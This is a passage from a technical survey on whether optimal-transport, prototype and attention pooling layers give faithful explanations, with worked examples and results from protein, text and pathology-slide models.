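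NaderiAlizadeh, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sliced Wasserstein Embedding*, train the directions to avoid such matchings. For each direction θ, they apply the matches from the line to the original vectors and compute

D(θ) = √(Σ Pᵢⱼ(θ) |xᵢ − zⱼ|²)

D is about 0.96 for the first direction in the table and 2.06 for the second. It is never smaller than the true Wasserstein distance, because that distance is the minimum over all transport plans and the matching on the line is one of them. A low value of D therefore means that the line's matching is nearly as good as the best one.

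Training minimises the usual prediction error, but the average of D over the training inputs has to stay below a limit c for every direction:

minimise prediction error + (α/2)(s₁² + … + s_L²)

subject to average D(θₗ) ≤ c + sₗ for every direction l

Each slack variable sₗ is a non-negative amount by which a direction may exceed the limit. Without slack, a strict limit might be impossible to meet. The term with α discourages large values of sₗ. To enforce the limits, the algorithm keeps a separate penalty for each direction, which grows while the direction exceeds its relaxed limit and shrinks while it is below that limit.

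Turning a line slightly usually leaves the order of the points unchanged, so sorting provides no gradient. During training, the algorithm therefore computes D with soft sorting, in which each place in the order holds a softmax-weighted mixture of the points. This takes more time, but the finished model can use ordinary sorting.

The constraint applies only to an average over the training set, so the matching for an individual input can still be poor. Training also adjusts the reference vectors, which appear in the formula for D, so it can meet the limit partly by moving them closer to the inputs. This lowers D for good and bad matchings alike. Comparing D with the Wasserstein distance for the same input and reference set would be a more direct check of the matching.

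The effect on accuracy is clearer. In one experiment, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues took patch vectors from three layers of an image transformer and trained only the pooling layer and a classifier for 200 types of object. They used 128 directions. Without the constraint, the average D was about 26 to 28, and they set the limit at 21. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test images.

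| Source of the patch vectors | Constrained | Unconstrained | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 47.9 |
| Layer 9 | 59.5 | 54.9 | 62.0 |
| Layer 12 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 60.2 |

The constraint helped in every case, but mean pooling was still better for the two later layers. With vectors from layer 12, the unconstrained version classified 97.2 per cent of the training images correctly, and the constrained version 71.2 per cent. The constraint evidently reduces overfitting, which could explain the improvement even if the matchings were no more meaningful.

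On three-dimensional shapes, both versions beat mean pooling, and the constrained one was better for every number of directions. For predicting where in the cell a protein ends up, the constraint's advantage shrank as the number of directions grew. NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues suspect that the constraint became impossible to satisfy for so many directions at once. The protein language model's own summary vector, which needs no extra pooling layer, did about as well on this task as the constrained embedding with 16 directions.

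## What transport plans and reference sets explain

Reference sets can help explain a network because someone can name their vectors once and use those names to interpret every new input. An attention map has no such reusable names. A bright patch on a tissue slide shows a pathologist where to look but not what is there, and *ProtoGTX* (Azuma, Kusuhara and Mizuno, 2026) criticizes attention scores in general for this. A reference set for tissue may have only 16 vectors to name, while slides often have more than 10,000 patches.

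However, the names we give to references can mislead. In the film review, A, B and C have the vectors (0.5, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 0), and the reference vectors are (2, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose we call these references "praise" and "neutral". C, the word "dull", goes entirely to "neutral", its closest reference. But the layer averages the inputs that arrive at each reference, so it passes on C's own −1, not the reference's 0. The word therefore seems neutral in the plan, even though the rest of the network receives a negative one. A larger reference set would make such mismatches smaller.

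### Where an input goes and how much it matters

A transport plan with equal masses gives every input the same total weight. In a protein of 1,000 amino acids, one at the active site and one in an unimportant loop each have a thousandth of the total weight, so the plan shows where each one's weight goes but not which amino acid matters more.

This limit comes from the marginal constraints, which some designs relax. *Unbalanced* transport lets inputs send out different amounts, subject to a penalty. *Revisiting Global Pooling through the Lens of Optimal Transport* (2022) shows that many existing pooling rules are special cases of unbalanced transport. The totals in such a plan can differ between inputs, but like attention weights, they can mislead, because an input with a large total still adds little if its vector is short.

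Suppose the masses are equal and a classifier's score is the first coordinate of the vector pooled at (2, 1). For the film review, this score is 1.5. If we hold the plan fixed, the score splits exactly into 1.33 from B, 0.17 from A and 0 from C. Attention followed by a linear classifier allows the same kind of split, so transport has no advantage here.

The split also does not predict what happens when an input is missing. In the table, the layer recomputes the plan for the remaining inputs and divides the mass equally among them.

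| Inputs present | Where A goes | Pooled at (2, 1) | Pooled at (0, 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Half to each | (1.5, 0.67) | (−0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| A and B | All to (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 2.0 |
| A and C | All to (2, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| B and C | – | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2.0 |

Removing C raises the score by 0.5, although none of C's mass went to (2, 1) and its term in the split was 0. A's vector stays the same throughout, but where its mass goes depends on the other inputs. With all three inputs, half of A's mass went to (2, 1) only because B could not fill that reference alone. Without C, B has enough mass to fill it, and all of A's mass goes to (0, 0). Without B, all of A's mass goes to (2, 1), because C is even further from (2, 1) than A is.

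Softmax weights change more simply when an input is removed. If we remove C and keep the attention scores of A and B fixed, their weights rise from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.67 and 0.33, still in a ratio of 2 to 1. Deleting an input with an attention weight near 0 hardly changes the layer's output, unless its value vector is very long. With a transport plan, deleting an input may considerably change the output even for a reference vector to which it had zero weight.

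Smoothing the plan reduces this effect but does not remove it. With ε = 2, A sends 48 per cent of its mass to (2, 1) when C is present and 12 per cent when C is absent. The effect is exaggerated here because there are only three inputs; deleting one amino acid from a protein of 1,000 barely changes the masses of the others. But erasure tests often delete a tenth or half of the input, which could redirect many of the remaining matches. Anyone who runs such a test on a transport layer should therefore report whether the plan was recomputed, just as anyone who tests attention this way should report whether the weights were rescaled.

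### Layers without a single plan

These arguments apply to layers where one plan supplies the pooling weights, such as the one by Mialon and colleagues, but RepSet and the sliced designs work differently.

RepSet passes on only the total score of each matching, which is a sum over pairs. In the earlier example, the hidden set contained (2, 1) and (1, 0), and B contributed 5 and A contributed 0.5 to the total of 5.5. If we delete B, A takes its place at (2, 1) and scores 1, so the total falls by 4.5. In general, deleting an input never raises a hidden set's total, and lowers it by at most the score of that input's pair, because all the other pairs are still allowed. Deleting an input without a partner therefore leaves the total unchanged.

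This makes RepSet's matchings easier to interpret than an equal-mass plan, at least when each hidden set is considered separately. But a prediction may depend on 50 hidden sets, and the classifier gives some of their totals positive weights and others negative ones. A faithful explanation would have to combine all 50 matchings using these weights.

Sliced embeddings also produce many matchings, one for each direction. The protein model of NaderiAlizadeh and Singh then merges the results for all the references. For each direction, it computes

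(w₁u₁ + … + wₘuₘ) − (w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ)

where rₖ is the position of reference k on the line, uₖ is the value matched with it, and wₖ is a learned weight. The protein's final vector has one such number per direction, so none of its coordinates belongs to a particular reference.

As in other sliced embeddings, the references affect these numbers only through their order on each line and through a constant (here, the second bracket), which a bias in the next layer could absorb. The references' exact positions are therefore largely arbitrary, even though a person would look at those positions to name the references.

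NaderiAlizadeh and Singh also train the positions on the lines without first placing the references among the amino-acid vectors. They use as many directions as these vectors have coordinates, so one could usually calculate where each reference would lie, but the training does not constrain that point to lie near a real amino acid's vector.

### Random references and shuffled matches

Experiments by NaderiAlizadeh and Singh give some reason to doubt that learned references serve as archetypes, as the two had hoped. For each task, they tried ten sizes of reference set, from 100 to 1,000, and either trained the references and directions or froze both at random values. In the frozen version, the pooling layer learns only the weights w₁ to wₘ, at most 1,000 numbers.

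The frozen version did best on the validation data for all four sizes of language model at predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins patented in later years. It also did best in most cases on DAVIS, a small collection of drugs and the proteins they bind. Random points are not archetypes of anything, so good accuracy on these tasks is not evidence that the references have a meaning.

Training did help on two other tasks, locating proteins within the cell and recognising enzymes. On the enzyme task, the frozen version did only about as well as mean pooling. But NaderiAlizadeh and Singh trained the references and directions together, so the improvement may have come from the directions alone.

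They also found that the advantage over mean pooling grew with protein length, as one would expect if a few important amino acids get lost in a long average. But they did not check whether the predictions depended on those amino acids. All these tests measure accuracy, and NaderiAlizadeh and Singh leave interpretability to future work. One of their ideas is to use known binding sites to choose the references, which would at least give the references a meaning from the start.

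Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) test learned references more directly in *PEAR-MIL*, a model for detecting cancer in tissue slides. It has three learned vectors, called prototypes, for tumour, normal tissue and background. Each prototype acts as an attention query, so there is no transport plan. The classifier receives a summary of the patches that resemble the prototypes, together with the output of an ordinary attention layer.

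The table compares the full model with versions in which Li and colleagues disrupted the prototypes. It reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the percentage chance that a slide with cancer gets a higher score than one without. Camelyon16 and Camelyon17 are collections of lymph-node slides.

| Version | Camelyon16, general image features | Camelyon16, pathology features | Camelyon17, pathology features |
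|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prototypes | 84.2 | 95.2 | 91.3 |
| Frozen random prototypes | 82.1 | 93.5 | 90.3 |
| Learned prototypes, shuffled | 83.7 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Zeros in place of the prototype summary | 75.7 | 94.1 | 91.2 |

With general image features, replacing the summary with zeros lowered performance by 8.5 points, but freezing the prototypes at random values lowered it by only 2.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from having additional summaries of the slide. With pathology features, the version with zeros did better than those with random or shuffled prototypes, and on Camelyon17 it almost matched the full model.

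Shuffling did more damage with pathology features than with general ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the prototypes matters more when the features are better. The row of zeros suggests another explanation, that a misleading summary is worse than none. Most of the differences are also small compared with the standard deviations across the five data splits, which range from 1.4 to 4.9 points.

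Frozen random prototypes can become meaningful in this model, because training can move the patch vectors towards them. This could not happen in the frozen protein model, where the language model and the directions were both fixed. The protein results are therefore stronger evidence that a layer can work well with meaningless references.

One can also shuffle the matches in a transport plan, much as Jain and Wallace shuffled attention weights. *Cross-Material Magnetic Core Loss Prediction via Operating-Condition Matching and Partial Optimal Transport* (2026) does this for a model that predicts energy losses in magnetic materials. The model uses a transport plan to match measurements of one material with those of another. Shuffling the matches while keeping all the totals raised the average matching cost 36-fold, but the average prediction error rose only from 7.98 to 8.44 per cent, and the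 error at the 95th percentile fell from 21.85 to 19.49 per cent. The result may not carry over to pooling layers, since this model does not use the plan for pooling, but the same test would be easy to run on one.

### What people see in the references

Skianis and colleagues based their claim that RepSet is easy to interpret on a model with 50 hidden sets that they trained on BBC sports articles. For each of five sets, they listed the words closest to its vectors and the word closest to its centre.

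| Words near the vectors | Word near the centre |
|---|---|
| chelsea, football, striker, club, champions | footballing |
| qualify, madrid, arsenal, striker, united, france | ARSENAL_Wenger |
| olympic, athlete, olympics, sport, pentathlon | Olympic_Medalist |
| penalty, cup, rugby, coach, goal | rugby |
| match, playing, batsman, batting, striker | batsman |

The sets seem to follow different sports, although "striker" appears in three of them. Some connection with sport was likely anyway, because every article is about sport and training moves each hidden vector towards or away from the words it matches. The list covers only a tenth of the hidden sets, and only Skianis and colleagues judged it.

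They found these words using cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, while RepSet finds its matches using dot products, which grow with length. A long hidden vector can therefore add far more to the score than a short one with the same neighbours. The list also doesn't show which sport each hidden set counts for or against, since that depends on the classifier's weights.

A smaller experiment by Skianis and colleagues shows that a reference set may be easy to describe but unnecessary. They trained RepSet to tell apart four sets of two points each, all with the same average. A model with two hidden sets did this perfectly, but its hidden sets had learned almost the same pattern, and a model with one hidden set was also perfect. It would be wrong to describe the two hidden sets as separate reasons for a prediction. These experiments tested accuracy and whether the vectors looked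 sensible, but not faithfulness.

Pathology is a better place to check names, because experts already have words for the patterns they see. Song, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe PANTHER in *Morphological Prototyping for Unsupervised Slide Representation Learning in Computational Pathology*. PANTHER summarises a slide with 16 prototypes found by k-means. It treats the slide's patches as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, one around each prototype, and calculates the probability that each patch belongs to each cloud. The summary lists each cloud's share of the patches, average vector and spread.

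At the start, all the clouds have the same share and spread, so the probabilities are a softmax of minus half the squared distances. This is the first row step of Sinkhorn's algorithm with ε = 2. In the film review, A would belong to (2, 1) with probability 18 per cent and to (0, 0) with probability 82 per cent. No column step forces the references to receive equal amounts, so deleting C would not change A's probabilities in this step. Song and colleagues found that one round of fitting was enough.

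PANTHER therefore avoids the forced matches of an equal-mass plan. Its shares are also easy to interpret, since each measures how much of the slide resembles one pattern. But every patch counts equally, and a pattern that covers much of a slide may not matter for the diagnosis.

A pathologist examined the prototypes and found that they corresponded to different kinds of tumour, connective tissue, immune cells and normal tissue. In lung cancer, two prototypes looked like adenocarcinoma and one like squamous cell carcinoma, and these appeared almost exclusively in slides of the matching type. The pathologist co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent assessment. Song and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on labelled patches of bowel tissue, applied it to the prototypes, and report strong agreement. This is good evidence that the prototypes represent recognisable tissue,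 but not that any particular prediction relied on them.

Their accuracy results give some evidence of which prototypes contain useful information. In classifying 30 types of brain tumour, a linear classifier that used all 16 prototypes had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.691. This fell to 0.471 with only the prototype that had the largest share of the slide, and to 0.038 with only the one that had the smallest. In predicting survival with kidney cancer, however, the largest prototype alone scored 0.741 and all 16 together scored 0.703, where 0.5 is chance. A prototype's share is therefore an unreliable guide to its importance. As in ROAR, each figure comes from a newly trained classifier, so these results don't show which prototypes the full model used.

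One result seems to conflict with the pathologist's reading. Song and colleagues also tested a classifier that received only the number of patches assigned to each prototype. If some prototypes occur almost only in one of the two lung cancers, this classifier should have separated the cancers easily, but its balanced accuracy was 0.429, below chance. Poor training may explain this result. Mean pooling scored only 0.571 in the same comparison, whereas Li and colleagues reached 91 per cent accuracy with mean pooling on lung slides from the same archive, using features from the same family of image models.

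ProtoGTX also begins with prototypes from k-means or an expert, and keeps them fixed as a named vocabulary. The model computes instead with a second set of prototypes, which it learns. A penalty in training pushes the learned prototypes' overall activation on each slide towards the proportions of the named patterns. On a slide that is half tumour and half connective tissue, the learned prototypes for the two tissues could swap all their patches and still match those proportions. The penalty discourages such errors only through differences in the proportions between slides.

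The model also has a path that bypasses the prototypes. It adds each patch's match with the learned prototypes to the patch's original features, which already include information from neighbouring patches. Azuma and colleagues tested each part separately on BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides.

| Features used | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch features only | 0.761 | 0.819 |
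| Prototype matches only | 0.789 | 0.845 |
| Both | 0.816 | 0.846 |

A model without prototypes is thus nearly as good as the full model, which may take much of its evidence from the path that its prototype map does not show. The version that uses only prototype matches would be easier to explain, because all its information passes through the prototypes. Its F1 score is practically the same as the full model's, and its balanced accuracy is lower, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

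To check what the prototypes mean, Azuma and colleagues used a vocabulary of seven stages of breast cancer. In one representative malignant slide, the areas that matched "invasive carcinoma" overlapped with a pathologist's markings and with the regions that drove the prediction. This is encouraging, but it is a visual comparison on a single slide. The overlap with the pathologist's markings tests agreement with experts. The overlap with the predictive regions is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because two maps can highlight the same tumour for different reasons.

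### Plans that match two proteins

*Fast and Interpretable Protein Substructure Alignment via Optimal Transport* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents PLASMA, a system that uses a transport plan without a reference set. PLASMA matches the amino acids of one protein with those of another to find shared functional parts, such as binding sites. Databases record the positions of many such sites, so one can check the plans against them.

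Wang and colleagues consider full transport unsuitable for this because it forces a match for every amino acid, which they call "often biologically meaningless". They therefore stop Sinkhorn's algorithm early and choose settings that produce sharper matches. Each round still ends with a row step, so the weights from each amino acid in the first protein sum to 1. If an amino acid has no good counterpart, its weight can be spread thinly over the other protein, but it cannot go unmatched.

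Their measure of agreement considers the m amino acids that belong to the known site in the second protein. If tⱼ is the total weight that amino acid j receives from the corresponding site in the first protein, then

label match score = 1 − (1/m) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − tⱼ)

The score is 1 if every amino acid in the second site receives a weight of at least 1 from the first site, and 0 if none receives any weight. The table gives the scores for protein families absent from the training data. The protein language models ANKH and ESM2 supplied the vectors, and the untrained version of PLASMA computes its costs directly from those vectors.

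| Type of site | ANKH, trained | ANKH, untrained | ESM2, trained | ESM2, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Binding site | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Active site | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Training helped a great deal with ESM2 but not with ANKH, whose vectors evidently already place corresponding amino acids close together. One weakness of the score is that it leaves out any weight the site receives from unrelated amino acids. Another is that PLASMA's training directly rewards a high score. Wang and colleagues note that a rival method gets a perfect score no matter how bad its matches are, because its weights have no fixed total.

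Wang and colleagues also checked some matches against the proteins' three-dimensional structures. A yeast protein and a mouse protein with only 21 per cent of their sequence in common shared a short helical motif, and the matched parts overlapped to within 0.18 ångström, less than the width of an atom. This match is convincing, but it is one of three examples that the researchers selected.

These tests are the most thorough check of a transport plan among the systems described here, but they measure only accuracy and agreement with biological annotations. A plan can identify the right site without showing what determined PLASMA's overall similarity score for the two proteins. PLASMA computes that score by multiplying the similarity of all the strongly matched amino acids by the strength of the single best run of consecutive matches, so other matches in the plan may have little influence on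 it, however clearly they stand out. A test of faithfulness would delete the known site from one protein and compare the drop in the score with the drop from deleting a random stretch of the same length.

### Missing tests of erasure and stability

No published study appears to have run an erasure test on a layer that pools with a transport plan, or to have checked whether such a layer learns the same references from different random starting values. Repeated runs, such as the five for each protein task, measure how much the accuracy varies, but two runs can be equally accurate with entirely different references.

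*GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) reports erasure tests on nine slide classifiers, none of which pools by transport to a reference set. Keeping only the patches with the most attention lowered the average F1 score by 0.078, while removing those patches lowered it by 0.033. Testing a transport layer in a similar way would not be difficult. One could remove all the patches that go mainly to the "tumour" reference, let the layer recompute its plan, and compare the result with removing the same number of random patches.

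A small effect would still need careful interpretation. Li and Su also examined an attention model on breast tissue and found that in 73 per cent of slides, at least two separate groups of up to eight patches could each preserve the prediction alone. If two references both collect tumour patches, removing one reference's patches may change the prediction little, even though the model uses both.

*Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals* (2025) tested the stability of prototypes in another kind of model. It trained a model for wearable-sensor data ten times, with different random seeds, and found that plots of the prototypes looked nearly identical. This is a weak test, since two plots can look alike without containing the same prototypes. A better test would pair each prototype with its closest counterpart in another run and check whether both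 match the same inputs.

*OPAL* (2026), which classifies photographs of birds, uses more exact measures. These include whether a prototype matches the same part of the bird, such as the wing, in different photographs, and whether it still does so after the experimenters add random noise. Both measures became much worse when the experimenters removed two mechanisms that keep the prototypes distinct and tied to a single region, but accuracy stayed the same.

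## Pooling layers built or trained to give faithful weights

Ordinary training optimizes a network for correct predictions and constrains the attention weights only through their effect on those predictions. Several groups have therefore changed the attention layer, or its training, to make the weights more trustworthy. Their results need careful reading, because a model trained to do well on a test of faithfulness may pass it without becoming any easier to explain.

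### Sparse weights and word-level training in text

Softmax gives every word some weight, however small. Sparse attention replaces it with a function that can produce exact zeros. One of the simplest, sparsemax, subtracts the same number τ from every attention score and replaces negative results with zero:

aᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − τ)

In this layer, τ is set so that the weights sum to 1. In the film review, A, B and C have attention scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 and values of 0.5, 2 and −1. This makes τ 0.945 and the weights 0.845, 0.155 and 0. C's zero weight is informative, since deleting C now leaves the layer's output unchanged. But A's large weight is as misleading as before, since deleting A raises the film score from 0.73 to 2.

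The zero guarantees less in a recurrent network, where information about the word C may already have reached the positions of A and B. In *Is Sparse Attention More Interpretable?* (2021), Clara Meister and colleagues studied three text classification tasks and found only a weak relationship between a word and the vector at its position, whether or not the attention was sparse. They found no other way to use a few heavily weighted vectors to identify a few influential words, and concluded that sparsity may even make attention a less plausible guide to the model's behaviour.

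A year earlier, Martin Tutek and Jan Šnajder had tried to repair the link between words and positions in *Staying True to Your Word*. They added a word-level objective to the training of recurrent classifiers. One version penalises the distance between the vector hᵢ at each position and the vector xᵢ of the word that stands there:

loss = classification loss + δ × average of ‖hᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Another version trains the network to recover masked words from the vectors at their positions. Tutek and Šnajder concluded that attention can give faithful explanations of recurrent networks trained this way. The objective does not include the attention weights, so the network is not trained directly to do well in tests of those weights. But a strong penalty pushes the network towards the word-by-word encoder of Jain and Wallace, in which attention already agreed fairly well with other measures. It also leaves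 the vectors less able to represent context such as negation.

George Chrysostomou and Nikolaos Aletras changed the weights themselves in a 2021 paper on task-specific scaling. For each word in the vocabulary, their models learn a number that multiplies the word's attention weight. This number is the same in every text, so it can reflect how much the word generally matters for the task. They tried three versions of the scaling with two attention mechanisms, five encoders and five datasets. In tests of faithfulness, the scaled weights did better than ordinary attention and three established explanation methods, without a loss of accuracy. These models, too, were trained only to classify correctly, so the tests are a reasonable check.

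### Adding up patch scores

Much of the later work concerns tissue slides. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways in which an attention map can mislead pathologists. Healthy tissue that resembles cancer may get a large weight because it is evidence against a diagnosis, but the map marks it the same way as a tumour. When a model chooses between several classes, the map also doesn't show which class a patch with a large weight supports.

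Their remedy is to change the order of two steps. An ordinary attention model adds up the weighted patch vectors and then applies a classifier g to the sum. The additive model applies the classifier to each weighted patch and then adds up the results:

ordinary score = g(a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ)

additive score = g(a₁h₁) + … + g(aₙhₙ)

Each term g(aᵢhᵢ) contains one number per class, positive or negative. These numbers are the patch scores. For each class, their sum over all patches is exactly the model's score before the final softmax.

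If g is linear, the two formulas give the same result, so the film model is already additive, with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and −0.1 for A, B and C. The change matters when g is a non-linear network, as in the models of Javed and colleagues. Suppose that g outputs 0 for evidence up to 0.5 and only the excess for anything higher. The ordinary model then turns the total of 0.8 into a score of 0.3. The additive model gives A and C a score of 0 and B a score of 0.1, for a total of 0.1. A raises the score in the ordinary model because its evidence is added to B's before the threshold is applied, but it adds nothing in the additive model because its own evidence is below the threshold.

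Javed and colleagues also claim that the patch scores are proportional to Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. The claim is correct if the attention weights stay fixed when patches are added or removed. If the model instead recomputes its softmax for each group, and an empty review scores 0, the Shapley values in the film review are 0.06, 1.30 and −0.56, which are not proportional to the additive scores of 0.3, 0.6 and −0.1. Additive scores show exactly what each patch contributed to the prediction, but they can still be wrong about how the prediction would change if a patch were removed.

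This also qualifies the claim in *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) that additive models' explanations are faithful by design. The paper left these models out of its removal tests on real slides partly for that reason, but a removal test would still have been informative, because softmax redistributes a removed patch's weight among the remaining patches.

As further evidence, Javed and colleagues plot the sum of the patch scores against the model's score for the whole slide and obtain a straight line. The model computes the slide's score as that sum, so a straight line was all but certain. More informatively, they compare the patch scores with a pathologist's outlines of tumours in lymph nodes, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every tumour patch ranks above every patch without tumour. The additive scores reach 0.42 and the same model's attention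 weights reach 0.36. This is a modest improvement in locating tumours, which is a different goal from identifying the patches the model relied on.

The additive maps also helped find errors. When the model classed a healthy lymph node as malignant, Javed and colleagues used the patch scores to trace the mistake to germinal centres, which are normal structures in the node. The attention map did not indicate this cause. Javed and colleagues then found that germinal centres had also caused several other false alarms.

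### What additivity costs

Javed and colleagues report that making a model additive did not reduce its accuracy, though they note that the constraint makes models less expressive. Chraki, Marza and colleagues compared the two designs again in *CAR-MIL* (2026), using image features from a model trained on pathology slides. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

| Task | Attention, Javed and colleagues | Additive, Javed and colleagues | Attention, Chraki and colleagues | Additive, Chraki and colleagues |
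|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases in lymph nodes (Camelyon16) | 75.0 | 84.6 | 98.7 | 98.2 |
| Two types of lung cancer | 94.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 94.6 |
| Three types of kidney cancer | 97.8 | 98.3 | – | – |
| Types of breast cancer | – | – | 95.3 | 93.7 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | – | – | 74.0 | 73.3 |

The additive model's large advantage on lymph nodes disappears with better features, and the model performs slightly worse on all four tasks in the newer comparison. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs, so using the additive model on real slides seems to reduce performance only a little.

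It can be larger when the answer depends on combinations. Hense and colleagues built artificial bags from pictures of handwritten digits. In their Adjacent Pairs task, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive numbers between 0 and 4, such as 2 and 3. No model can follow this rule by giving each digit a fixed score and checking whether the bag's total is above a threshold. The totals for the positive bags {0, 1} and {2, 3} would both have to be above the threshold, and those for the negative bags {0, 2} and {1, 3} below it. This is impossible because both pairs of bags contain the same four digits and so have the same combined total.

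An additive attention model is slightly more flexible, because a digit's weight depends on the rest of the bag. Its AUC on this task was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for ordinary attention pooling and 0.92 for a transformer. A gene mutation may likewise change the tumour, its surroundings and healthy tissue, and Hense and colleagues point out that a model may have to consider all three together.

An ordinary attention model can also provide patch scores. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *DTFD-MIL*, argue that attention is not a rigorous indicator of which patches are positive, and instead multiply each weighted patch vector by an average gradient. If the classifier is linear, their formula reduces to aₖ(w · hₖ), the patch's exact term in the score. They then convert each patch's class scores into probabilities, which the model uses to choose which patches to pass to a second attention layer.

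*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) presents a later pathology model and describes Additive MIL and SI-MIL as the only inherently interpretable slide classifiers known at the time. It objects that Additive MIL still produces a heat map, which gives users limited insight. SI-MIL describes patches by measured properties of cell nuclei, which are easier to name, but it gets those properties from another network and inherits that network's mistakes.

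### Relevance propagation on slides

Hense and colleagues leave the model unchanged and explain it with layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, xMIL-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, as Ali and colleagues did. It does not require an additive classifier, and it works even when a transformer mixes the patches first.

They require that a patch's score can depend on the other patches, that its sign shows whether the patch supports or opposes the label, and that its size reflects the strength of the effect. To test the first two properties, they use artificial bags in which the labelling rule determines the role of every digit. In the 4-Bags task, the label is 1 if the bag contains an 8, 2 if it contains a 9, 3 if it contains both and 0 otherwise, so a 9 counts against label 1. An explanation should rank supporting digits highest and opposing digits lowest. Its score is the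 average of the areas under two precision-recall curves, one for supporting digits and one for opposing digits.

On 4-Bags with ordinary attention pooling, relevance propagation scored 0.91, attention 0.53 and a random ranking 0.31. Additive patch scores reached 0.79. Single, a simple method that gives the model each patch alone and uses its prediction as the patch's score, reached 0.87. Relevance propagation was best in five of the six combinations of task and ordinary model, and integrated gradients was best in the sixth, with 0.93 against 0.91.

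The known right answers for these tasks describe the rule, which the network may not have learned. On 4-Bags the models classified almost every bag correctly, so they had presumably learned something close to the rule. On Adjacent Pairs they made more mistakes, and a perfectly faithful explanation of a mistaken model could get a low score. The same problem affects comparisons with the additive model, which was less accurate on all three tasks.

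For real slides, Hense and colleagues removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, which is lower when confidence falls sooner. They used only slides that the model had classified correctly.

| Task | Attention pooling: attention | Attention pooling: Single | Attention pooling: LRP | Transformer: rollout | Transformer: Single | Transformer: LRP |
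|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases in lymph nodes | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Two types of lung cancer | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HPV infection in head and neck cancer | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Random removal gave areas between 0.84 and 1.00. Relevance propagation was best in every column pair, and attention was hardly better than chance for HPV infection. Nobody trained the models or the method to do well in this test, so the results are good evidence. But part of the advantage probably comes from the sign, because a ranking by attention removes opposing patches along with supporting ones, which can keep the model's confidence high.

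One HPV slide shows how Single can fail. The model gave the whole slide a probability near 0, but gave every patch between 0.95 and 0.97 when shown that patch alone. The resulting map contains almost no information about the slide's prediction. The model had been trained on slides with thousands of patches, so its response to a bag of one patch is weak evidence of how it uses that patch among the others. Relevance propagation found evidence for an infection at the border of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist who examined the border found a higher density of immune cells, which is a known but not universal sign of HPV.

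In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to ten datasets, three kinds of model and two sets of image features. They removed patches in both orders and measured the area between the two curves, as Achtibat and colleagues had done with words. Attention maps were unfaithful in almost all cases. Relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Single consistently did better than the other methods, although the best choice depended on the task and the model.

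The result for integrated gradients is surprising because in the 2024 experiments on transformers it did no better than random removal on three of the four tasks. The newer study used different image features and more kinds of prediction, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. It is better to run the removal test on the particular slide model being explained, as Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend, than to rely on an average over other models.

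*Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, notes that a heat map marks influential regions but does not explain how the model combines their evidence. All these maps share that limit. In Adjacent Pairs, for instance, a map can highlight the 2 and the 3 without showing that neither would have been enough alone. The paper's method measures how closely a model's behaviour matches decision rules that people can read.

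### A second attention map for opposing evidence

Chraki and colleagues try to make attention itself distinguish supporting from opposing patches. Their model, CAR-MIL, has two attention modules that use the same patch vectors and the same classifier. The factual module produces the prediction. The counterfactual module learns a different set of weights that would weaken the case for the correct label. Let u and u′ be the two sets of attention scores before softmax, and F(u) and F(u′) the resulting class scores. Training minimises

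classification loss + α × CE(F(u) − F(u′), y) + λ × D(u, u′)

The classification loss applies only to the factual module. The cross-entropy CE is low here if switching from the counterfactual to the factual weights raises the score of the correct class y more than the scores of other classes. D is the distance between the two sets of attention scores, for instance their average absolute difference.

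Suppose the counterfactual module swaps the attention scores of B and C in the film review. The weights become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the film score falls from 0.8 to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes from favourable to unfavourable. The tripled weight of "dull" correctly shows that the word is evidence against the film.

But the largest counterfactual weight is still on "superb". If the two maps stay close together, as D requires, opposing evidence appears in the difference between them, not in the counterfactual map. On the BRACS breast tissue slides, the maps did not stay close. Their correlation was −0.67 with the average absolute difference as D, and 0.20 (standard deviation 0.63) with a cosine-based distance. The counterfactual map is easier to read as a map of opposing evidence when it is far from the factual one, so the two parts of the training objective conflict.

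Chraki and colleagues tested the maps on two of the digit tasks from *xMIL*. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve in per cent, first for finding supporting digits and then averaged over supporting and opposing digits. The row for single patches shows the results of applying the method Single to the plain attention model.

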